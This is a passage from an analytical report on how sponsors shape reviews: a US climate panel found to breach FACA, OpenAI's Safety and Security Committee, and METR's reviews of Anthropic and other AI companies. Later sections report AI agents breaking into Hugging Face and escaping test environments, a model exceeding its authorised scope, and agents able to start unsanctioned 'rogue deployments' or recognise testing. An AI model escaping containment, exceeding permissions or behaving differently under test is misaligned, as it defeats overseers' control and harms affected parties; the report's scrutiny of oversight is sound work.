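Wright's officials gave up control over the text. Fisher promised to do everything he could to preserve every word the authors wrote, and on 23 May he told them that "the powers that be" had accepted their full editorial control. The emails suggest that he largely kept his promise. He offered comments on readability and told the authors to ignore him if he seemed to be changing the substance. Wright read drafts and could send comments. On 25 July Fisher asked for the preface, which thanked "anonymous peer reviewers",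 to say more accurately that the reviewers came from the department and its national laboratories.

The department controlled when the report came out. In May, Curry, Christy, Spencer and McKitrick all wanted it published well before the EPA's proposal. Curry said that otherwise it "risks looking politicized". Fisher warned them that early publication would be hard to secure, and it did not happen. Curry later told a reporter that officials had delayed publication to coincide with the proposal. By the time the report came out, the EPA had had the text for two months, while outside scientists had not seen it.

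The authors discussed outside review several times. Koonin suggested in April, and again in July, that the National Academies, the bodies that advise the US government on science, should examine the report. He thought this would show that the group would consider other views. Fisher liked the idea and Curry agreed, until McKitrick talked her out of it. He believed the Academies had rewritten the terms of reference of an earlier inquiry into a disputed temperature reconstruction to protect its author. He predicted that their president would decide on the headline she wanted and "work backwards to the required report and the required team of writers". McKitrick understood how a sponsor can decide a review's result through its mandate and members, but he does not seem to have applied the argument to his own group.

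The department relied on internal reviewers instead. Fisher planned to include all eight proposed national laboratory scientists, even people "sure to hate the report". Duffy calculates that the reviewers had about two days, one of them a Sunday, to read 149 dense pages. They called passages misleading in 29 places, and the authors changed nine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration's Unlawful Actions* (2026) quotes one reviewer's complaint that the draft covered "only a very small subset of the literature since 2020". Others objected to the draft's reliance on blogs, think-tank papers and the authors' own unreviewed work.

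A political appointee had told the authors that they would probably reject most of the comments, and had advised them to keep edits minimal. The records also show that the EPA had asked the department to avoid changes that would alter the page numbers, presumably because the EPA had already cited those pages in its proposal. If so, the authors had less freedom to make edits by July, since a serious correction would have disrupted the citations in another agency's document. The department did not publish the reviewers' criticisms with the report, and they became public only through the lawsuit.

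### What the law required

The plaintiffs sued under FACA, the 1972 law on groups that advise federal agencies. Congress passed the law because it feared that private interests were influencing officials through committees the public could not see. As an example, Congress cited a committee on industrial waste that had no members from conservation or consumer groups. Campaigners had also used the law against a US commission on artificial intelligence.

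FACA applies to any committee, panel, task force or similar group that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice. According to the complaint by the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency must first explain to the government's General Services Administration why it needs the committee, then announce the committee publicly. The committee may not meet until the agency has filed a charter stating its objectives and scope. The committee must give at least fifteen days' notice of its meetings, open them to the public with few exceptions, and keep detailed minutes. Anyone may inspect its drafts and working papers, except material exempt under the freedom of information law.

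Two further rules address capture. A committee must have a fair balance, both in its members' points of view and in the functions it performs. The agency must file a plan setting out which points of view a balanced committee needs and how it will find people who hold them. The agency must also ensure that the advice is the committee's independent judgement and is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

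Together these rules limit most of the ways a sponsor can decide a result, but the sponsor keeps some influence. A charter puts the question on record, but the question can still be unfair. The balance rule also refers to the committee's functions, so an agency might argue that a panel whose job is to present a minority view needs only people who hold it. Wright's department never announced the group, so it did not have to make that argument.

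The members met in private at least 18 times. In June one official told them, "I cannot stress enough the importance of our silence and restraint". In July, when a reporter asked Christy about his role, he said he was unpaid and available if the department needed him. The senators' letter also quotes an email in which Koonin asked Spencer for a private email address, because Spencer's university account might be open to public records requests.

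### The ruling of 30 January 2026

The government argued that FACA did not cover the group. The Act exempts groups that officials assemble to exchange facts or information, and the department said the five members had only reviewed the literature. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025) quotes his view that calling the report a mere review "borders on sophistry". The report had warned against "aggressive" policies to cut emissions, and Young held that any reasonable jury would see advice in its conclusion.

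After that, the government stopped defending the case on its merits. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reports that its lawyer told a December hearing, "We are not contesting the merits of the FACA case against DOE". In his four-page decision of 30 January 2026, Young declared that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". Because the government had conceded, he did not need to weigh evidence on how unbalanced the group was or how far Wright had influenced it. The decision is therefore strong authority that the department broke the law, but it offers little evidence of how member selection and sponsor control affected the group's conclusions, for which the emails are a better source.

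Young dismissed the EPA from the case. The Climate Litigation Database quotes his finding of "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department and Wright had violated FACA. A week earlier, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) had called the emails indisputable proof that the EPA colluded with the group. The two statements are partly compatible, because the emails show the agencies coordinating on the deadline, branding and page numbers, but coordinating with another department's committee does not necessarily breach FACA.

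The report nevertheless stayed on the department's website. Young treated the plaintiffs' injury as a lack of information, which he was satisfied the government had repaired by disclosing the records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), the department said it was pleased that he had refused to stop it from using the report or keeping it online. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* reports that he had also refused a preliminary injunction in September because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without the records, they had already commented on the report, and they could challenge any later decision that relied on it.

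This remedy addressed the breach of the openness rules but not the lack of balance. By January the report had been public for six months and the group no longer existed, so nobody could add the missing members. In May 2026 the judgment was still the latest district court entry in the Climate Litigation Database, which suggests that neither side had appealed by then.

### What the EPA did with the report

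When the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it no longer relied on the report. DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about much of the science behind the finding. McKitrick told DeSmog that the group played no part in the rulemaking and that its remit was to write a report for the Energy Department.

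He was right that the authors did not draft the rule, but Fisher had told them in April 2025 that the EPA would include their work in its rulemaking. In May, when the draft introduction distanced the authors from the EPA's process, Fisher suggested acknowledging that the report "is designed to inform the EPA's policymaking process". In the proposed rule, the EPA said it had "reviewed and relied upon" the report.

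The repeal ultimately did not depend on the report, and some of the authors had expected this. In April 2025 Spencer had heard that the government's lawyers thought they could win without the science, and McKitrick had circulated an essay that recommended a purely legal argument. The report probably had its main effect on the public argument in the second half of 2025, when the EPA could cite a scientific document with the Energy Department's seal on it. The EPA may have dropped the report because of the lawsuit, the scientific criticism or a preference for the legal case, but the emails end too early to show why.

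### The members' reply

The group and the department have a reasonable case. The five members are qualified, have long publication records and wrote what they believed. Their preface says there was "no editorial oversight" by the government, and they described the report as a draft and invited comments. They also argue that the official assessments are themselves one-sided. Christy recalled a briefing for the latest National Climate Assessment, the government's regular report on how climate change affects the United States, at which the lead official said the science was settled. In an early draft of their report, the group criticised thousands of papers for treating a worst-case emissions scenario as the normal course of events, a criticism with support from published climate researchers.

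The emails mostly support the claim about editing, but a sponsor who has picked five people for their views has little need to edit their work. The lack of interference shows that the conclusions were honestly theirs, which few critics need to dispute, but not that the group could have reached different ones.

The invitation to comment is weaker. The public had 32 days, from 1 August to 2 September, and the EPA had already used the report by the time comments opened. Curry expected the group to spend much time on replies and a fuller second version. On 4 September, two days after comments closed, the government told the court that it had disbanded the group. When a journalist from *Nature* asked about peer review in August, McKitrick suggested replying that they were preparing the report "following all standard procedures". He knew about the hurried internal review, and in May he had wanted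 a modest title partly because no outsider had reviewed the text.

The complaint that assessments are one-sided is the best argument for commissioning a team of critics, as it was for Team B. Wright was fairly open about the group's purpose in his foreword, where he said that its conclusions differed from the mainstream narrative and that he wanted to provide "balance". Readers could have compared the critics' case with the National Climate Assessment and judged for themselves.

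Two things undermine this defence. First, the foreword also said that the report "faithfully reports the state of climate science today", which presents it as a balanced account rather than one side's case. Second, the administration had made the other side's case harder to find by dismissing more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment and taking down the website that carried the last one.

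### What a different panel would have written

More than 85 scientists published a 459-page reply that called the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. Their reply shows that a panel with different members could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same literature. But they had volunteered to rebut the report, so they were no more a neutral sample than the five people Wright chose. The National Academies published a separate review on 17 September, which concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute and had grown stronger since 2009. McKitrick would say that the Academies also choose the members of their panels.

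The authors' expectations are harder to dismiss. In his email of 19 April, Spencer wrote that if a vote or a count of published citations decided the matter, "we lose the science argument". He was in effect predicting that a panel drawn from the whole field would have found against him, though he thought the majority was wrong, and majorities sometimes are. Wright had asked him to help choose the panel.

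## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024

In May 2024 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a committee to review OpenAI itself, whereas Team B and the Climate Working Group both attacked other people's work. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman is no longer a member of the committee, which still exists and has the power to stop a model's release.

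OpenAI's leadership was already in dispute over safety and trust. The board had removed Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* recounts that the company then disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the existential dangers of AI, after both its leaders resigned. Superalignment did research, whereas the new committee's job was to make recommendations. Morris (2024) was therefore not quite right to write, in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, that Altman would now lead a new team with the same charge.

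### The mandate and the members

OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that the committee would be responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board on critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to "evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards" within 90 days.

Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, the chair; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were OpenAI staff: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). Including Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company under review.

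Two more outsiders later joined both the board and the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August, with less than three weeks of the review left, that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would join too. If all the original members were still serving by then, company staff held six of the eleven committee seats.

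OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security.

The committee's recommendations went to the full board, which included Altman and the committee's three other leaders. After the board's review, OpenAI would publish "an update on adopted recommendations".

### The four controls

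OpenAI's board wrote a question broad enough for the members to criticise almost any safety process, but the words "further develop" suggested that the existing processes were a sound base. A week before it announced the committee, in a statement for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) had called its models "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". It repeated the phrase in the announcement, and so gave its view of the answer on the day it commissioned the review.

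That summer, US senators asked OpenAI about its employment practices and its "fidelity to its public promises" as well as its safety testing, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz with answers due by 13 August. The committee's members could have raised the questions of whether OpenAI had kept its promises and why the leaders of Superalignment had left, but their mandate did not mention either subject.

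The board also chose the members, several of whom had to evaluate their own departments. Madry, Weng, Schulman and Knight knew the weak points better than any outsider, and a head of security may well welcome a review that recommends more security staff. But they were less likely to conclude that their own work had failed. OpenAI had started training its next major model shortly before the review began, and they were also unlikely to say that it should not have done so.

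Time and access were probably the committee's strengths. It had about twice as long as Wright gave his climate authors, and most of its members worked at OpenAI and could question colleagues directly. But OpenAI did not say what documents the committee read, whom it interviewed or whether it spoke to anyone who had resigned.

The most serious problem was OpenAI's control over what was published. Its promise to publish covered only what the board adopted, and only "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". If the committee had found a serious fault and the board had rejected the remedy, OpenAI would not have had to tell the public about either.

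### The chief executive's seat

Altman could influence the review at every stage. As a director, he could help set the committee's mandate and choose its members. As a member of the committee, he could dispute draft findings, and he would know who had made each criticism. The five staff members worked for him, and any who thought he was releasing a model too quickly had to say so in front of him. He could then take part in the board's decision on the recommendations, and his company wrote the public account of them.

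There is no public evidence that Altman used this influence to soften a finding, block a recommendation or discourage a colleague from speaking, and he may have said very little. OpenAI published no minutes, drafts or votes with the result, so outsiders have no records to check like Fisher's emails or the minutes of Pipes's panel.

The objection to Sam Altman's seat on the committee holds even without misconduct, because employees may hold back in front of their chief executive even if he wants them to be frank. If the committee then reports a mild result, readers cannot tell whether it found few problems or decided not to mention them.

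As a member, Sam Altman could explain past decisions and commit the company to changes, and he could not complain later that nobody had consulted him. But the committee could have had most of these benefits by calling him as a witness.

### The result of September 2024

OpenAI published the outcome in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September, three weeks after the 90 days ended. The update described recommendations in five areas and said the company was adopting them. It did not attach a report by the committee, describe any faults the members had found or say whether the board had rejected anything.

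The first recommendation was independent governance of safety, which meant changing the committee's own form. On security, OpenAI said it was working to separate information more tightly within the company and add staff to round-the-clock security teams. It promised to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. The fifth recommendation was a single safety framework with clearly defined criteria for launching a model, which the committee would approve.

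Little of this could have embarrassed the company. Most of the commitments had no date or number that an outsider could check, and some of the text described things OpenAI was already doing, such as publishing safety reports with its models and working with a national laboratory. Two of the recommendations do imply criticism, though they leave readers to infer it. The call for clearly defined launch criteria suggests that the earlier criteria were less clear, and the call for the committee to become independent implies that it was not independent enough.

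The recommendations may have been mild because the members thought the processes were basically good, so their mildness does not prove that OpenAI had captured the review. But under the publication rule, the public could have read exactly the same page even if the committee had also recommended postponing a particular model and the board had refused.

The change in membership is the best evidence that Altman did not control the outcome. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported his departure. The new committee consisted of Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and it also left out Taylor and the five staff members. A chief executive determined to keep his influence would probably not have welcomed this, but the change also answered an obvious criticism, and Altman remained on OpenAI's board with all four members. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato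 di sicurezza "indipendente"* questioned how independent that made them, and pointed out that nobody on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of that company's content decisions, sits on Meta's board.

Company leaders would brief the new committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release that the rest of the board wanted. In a document for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. By then, the committee had reviewed at least one set of tests, for the reasoning model o1, but OpenAI's September 2024 update did not say what the members thought of them.

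### The undertakings of 2025

At first the committee's powers rested on a decision of OpenAI's board. In 2025 OpenAI, whose parent is a nonprofit, needed two state attorneys general not to object to a plan that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general used the opportunity to secure the committee's position.

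According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee must remain part of the nonprofit. It may require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the commercial company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders, on safety and security issues.

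OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) traces the committee's powers to a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's board gave on 15 September 2024, the day before the recommendations came out. Altman was a director, so he presumably signed it. The agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to court.

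These terms strengthen the committee's authority and make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, though notice does not give the attorney general a veto. The California agreement does not bar executives from sitting on the committee again. It also does not require the committee to publish its findings, or OpenAI to disclose that the committee has stopped a release, so OpenAI still controls what the public learns about how the committee uses its authority.

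Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, doubted that the formal powers meant much. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement. The coalition's appeal, published by the Economic Security Project, cited new evidence from a lawsuit about how OpenAI treated its nonprofit status.

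### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisors and "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Outside researchers also investigated. Schulman, who had served on the committee in 2024 and had since left OpenAI, publicly asked for a detailed transcript of the attack. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wanted to know more about how AI companies use their own systems internally and how they test products before release.

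Toner had identified a difficulty for the committee. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but the attack happened during testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The committee may also oversee development, but it can intervene in a test only if it knows something is wrong, and under the 2024 arrangements it relied heavily on company leaders for briefings.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping their test environment. If company leaders missed those signs, their briefings to the committee would have left them out. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint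 also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to which the committee belongs, as a defendant. No court had ruled on the claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 and paused some training and testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The CBS report does not mention the committee, which may have ordered the delay, endorsed it or only heard about it. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the decision a good one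 but asked whether the public could trust companies to judge such risks while they are in a race.

The board had meanwhile appointed a member with a very different outlook, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the committee in September. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would also be a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board.

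A sponsor that wanted only reassurance would probably not have chosen Christiano. His appointment makes the committee more likely to reach a harsh conclusion, but it doesn't make that conclusion more likely to be published. He asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The case for an internal committee

OpenAI's committee has advantages that outside reviewers rarely have. Its directors can see confidential material without first negotiating a contract, which saves time before a launch. They can also order a delay, whereas an outsider can usually only recommend one.

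OpenAI's first attempt to place outside assessors inside its offices shows how much differences in access matter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approved the individual researchers and chose which staff they could speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

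The committee's better access is less useful if employees are afraid to tell it what they know. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees involved in the Hugging Face investigation became a public dispute (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made other staff more cautious. David Robinson, who had led work on safety transparency, left the company and called its safety culture broken. He complained that OpenAI tended to fix problems only after they had appeared (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

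Critics of the committee mostly want independence and disclosure, and OpenAI could disclose more while keeping the advantages of an internal body. It could publish the recommendations as the committee wrote them, including those the board rejected, and remove only details that would help an attacker.

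## METR's reviews of Anthropic and three other AI companies, 2025–2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between August 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly let METR read the company's private arguments about how dangerous its models are and publish an opinion on them. METR also published notes on what it saw, when it saw it and what rights Anthropic had over METR's text, so outsiders can follow how those terms changed between reviews. OpenAI, by contrast, never said what its safety committee had read in 2024.

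### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. Most of its income comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct, though it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. METR therefore has no paid contract to lose, but it still needs the companies' goodwill because it can't read their private documents without their consent.

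METR also has some stake in the system it reviews. It had earlier prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows that approach. At first the policy mainly addressed misuse by people, but it also contained commitments for later models that might cause harm through their own behaviour. Anthropic's first risk report on that subject was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described the work as "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by colleagues inside the company and one by METR.

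The first outside review was therefore a practice run. Anthropic wrote further risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed parts of both. Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, and experts cited in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, regard this as a threat to the reviewers' independence.

### The pilot review, October 2025

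Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August 2025 arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team saw both the full text and the version Anthropic planned to publish. It also saw the internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

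An outsider's main difficulty is not knowing which documents to ask for. METR tried to address this with an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or explain. One was that the company held no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. A company takes a bigger risk by answering a direct question falsely than by leaving an awkward fact out of a report. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

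METR then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence. METR could not publish the answers or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. It admitted at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

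The checklist did turn up one mistake. Anthropic had first answered that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure affects how far anyone can rely on that reasoning as evidence. Anthropic's staff had not caught the mistake before METR asked for details. The company then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

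METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been overconfident in places, particularly about what its tests could rule out. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would use the check to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic kept to this and made no changes, but a reviewer with a harsher verdict would have had only that understanding to rely on.

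### Why METR published two versions

When a company corrects its report during a review, the reviewer drops the criticisms the company has addressed. The report improves, but the public reads a milder review and never learns how weak the first draft was. A company could even submit a poor draft, let the reviewer find the flaws, and publish the corrected version alongside a review with few criticisms left.

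METR dealt with this in its next review, which concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a draft report on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and returned its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and the next day METR submitted two reviews, one of each draft, for Anthropic's publication check.

The appendix to METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, lists every issue that METR removed after Anthropic revised the report: two significant issues, six minor ones and one that METR had already downgraded. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had based a central argument on a single stage of training, although a model could also acquire bad goals in other stages. METR recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Readers can compare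 the two reviews to see what the company changed.

### Judging redactions

Anthropic's public report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR had read the hidden passages and judged them by four criteria:

- the general nature and scope of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
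- whether the hidden material mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

The last of these is the most useful to an outsider, because METR could answer it without revealing the passage. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, with small reservations. Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm.

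The criteria cover only what Anthropic wrote in its report and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in private messages that it never put in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it. In several places METR withdrew or softened a criticism because of such a message. That was fair to Anthropic, but readers must trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

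### What METR disputed in 2026

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

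Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all changed their answers. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but Anthropic had not described it in enough detail for METR to tell. The five may have misread the question. But as far as METR's account shows, Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers were inconvenient, and that alone would tend to move the result in one direction.

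METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It objected that another staff survey had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR again published two versions and recommended the original.

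METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk was low. One would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was reluctant to offend a company whose cooperation it needed, so the agreement alone is weak evidence of METR's independence. The May review is better evidence, because METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument and based its own view partly on tests that Anthropic did not run.

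### The veto

Anthropic had a general right to veto the Opus 4.6 review but did not use it. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto much less dangerous, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never been published.

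METR said in March that it wanted future publication checks to cover only redactions. The veto remained in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, since they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers adjusted some wording and methodology after hearing from the company but changed no conclusions. Anthropic had engaged them before it agreed to new terms with METR in October.

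### The four-company pilot

In its earlier reviews, METR commented on a company's own argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, METR wrote the assessment itself and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

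Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and supervised them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report, which METR wrote. METR called the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

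The companies kept other rights, and METR made some concessions of its own, which it disclosed in a footnote.

The companies' most important right was to leave unannounced at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company would apparently have received METR's private report before giving that approval, so it could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. The company with the worst report would have the strongest reason to leave. Four companies finished, and there is no sign that a fifth took part and withdrew, but readers cannot rule it out. If one did, the published picture of the industry would probably be too favourable.

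The option to exit silently gave METR a reason to phrase criticism gently even if no company used it, since an unhappy company could leave and withdraw its information.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It said that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text did not note these removals. Some claims would therefore seem less well supported to readers than they did to METR. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, so a more stubborn reviewer might have kept more details in.

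In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. If a reviewer cuts weak criticism but keeps weak praise, the company looks better than the evidence warrants, even if each cut is reasonable. METR did not say whether it treated favourable claims the same way.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, partly because it had planned to study whether the industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk (METR, 2025). But this meant customers and regulators could not tell from the report which company to worry about. A company with poor precautions could avoid being singled out, and the most careful one got no credit.

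All these terms tend to make a report milder. METR found that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR published the first part of this finding even though it was unwelcome to the companies and the terms favoured them, so it deserves more weight. The second part was reassuring, and a missing company or an unmarked redaction could have affected it more.

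### Why METR accepted these terms

METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It gave the silent exit as an example. The process had no established template, and METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It still stood by its claims and conclusions, but wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

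METR had a fairly strong case for accepting the terms. The companies were free to refuse, and without the concessions there might have been no report, or a report on only one or two of them. METR got access to unreleased models and published a finding over which none of the four companies had a veto. It also told readers about the terms, which is more than most sponsors or reviewers in this position have done.

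METR's confidence in its own conclusions is less helpful, because companies that withdrew silently could distort the overall picture even if METR reported accurately on those that remained. A commenter on METR's post identified the underlying problem, which is that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### New terms in October 2026

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV, six METR staff members received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could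 question in public without revealing what they covered.

These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

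The new terms do not apply to every reviewer. NDTV describes three tiers, and reviewers in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, was in that tier. Outside reviewers of the same risk report can therefore differ greatly in how freely they can criticise it.

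Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standards well. It is harder to call METR operationally independent, because it relies on the companies for access to their models and, by its own account in May, has to maintain good relations with them.

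### When the evidence is secret

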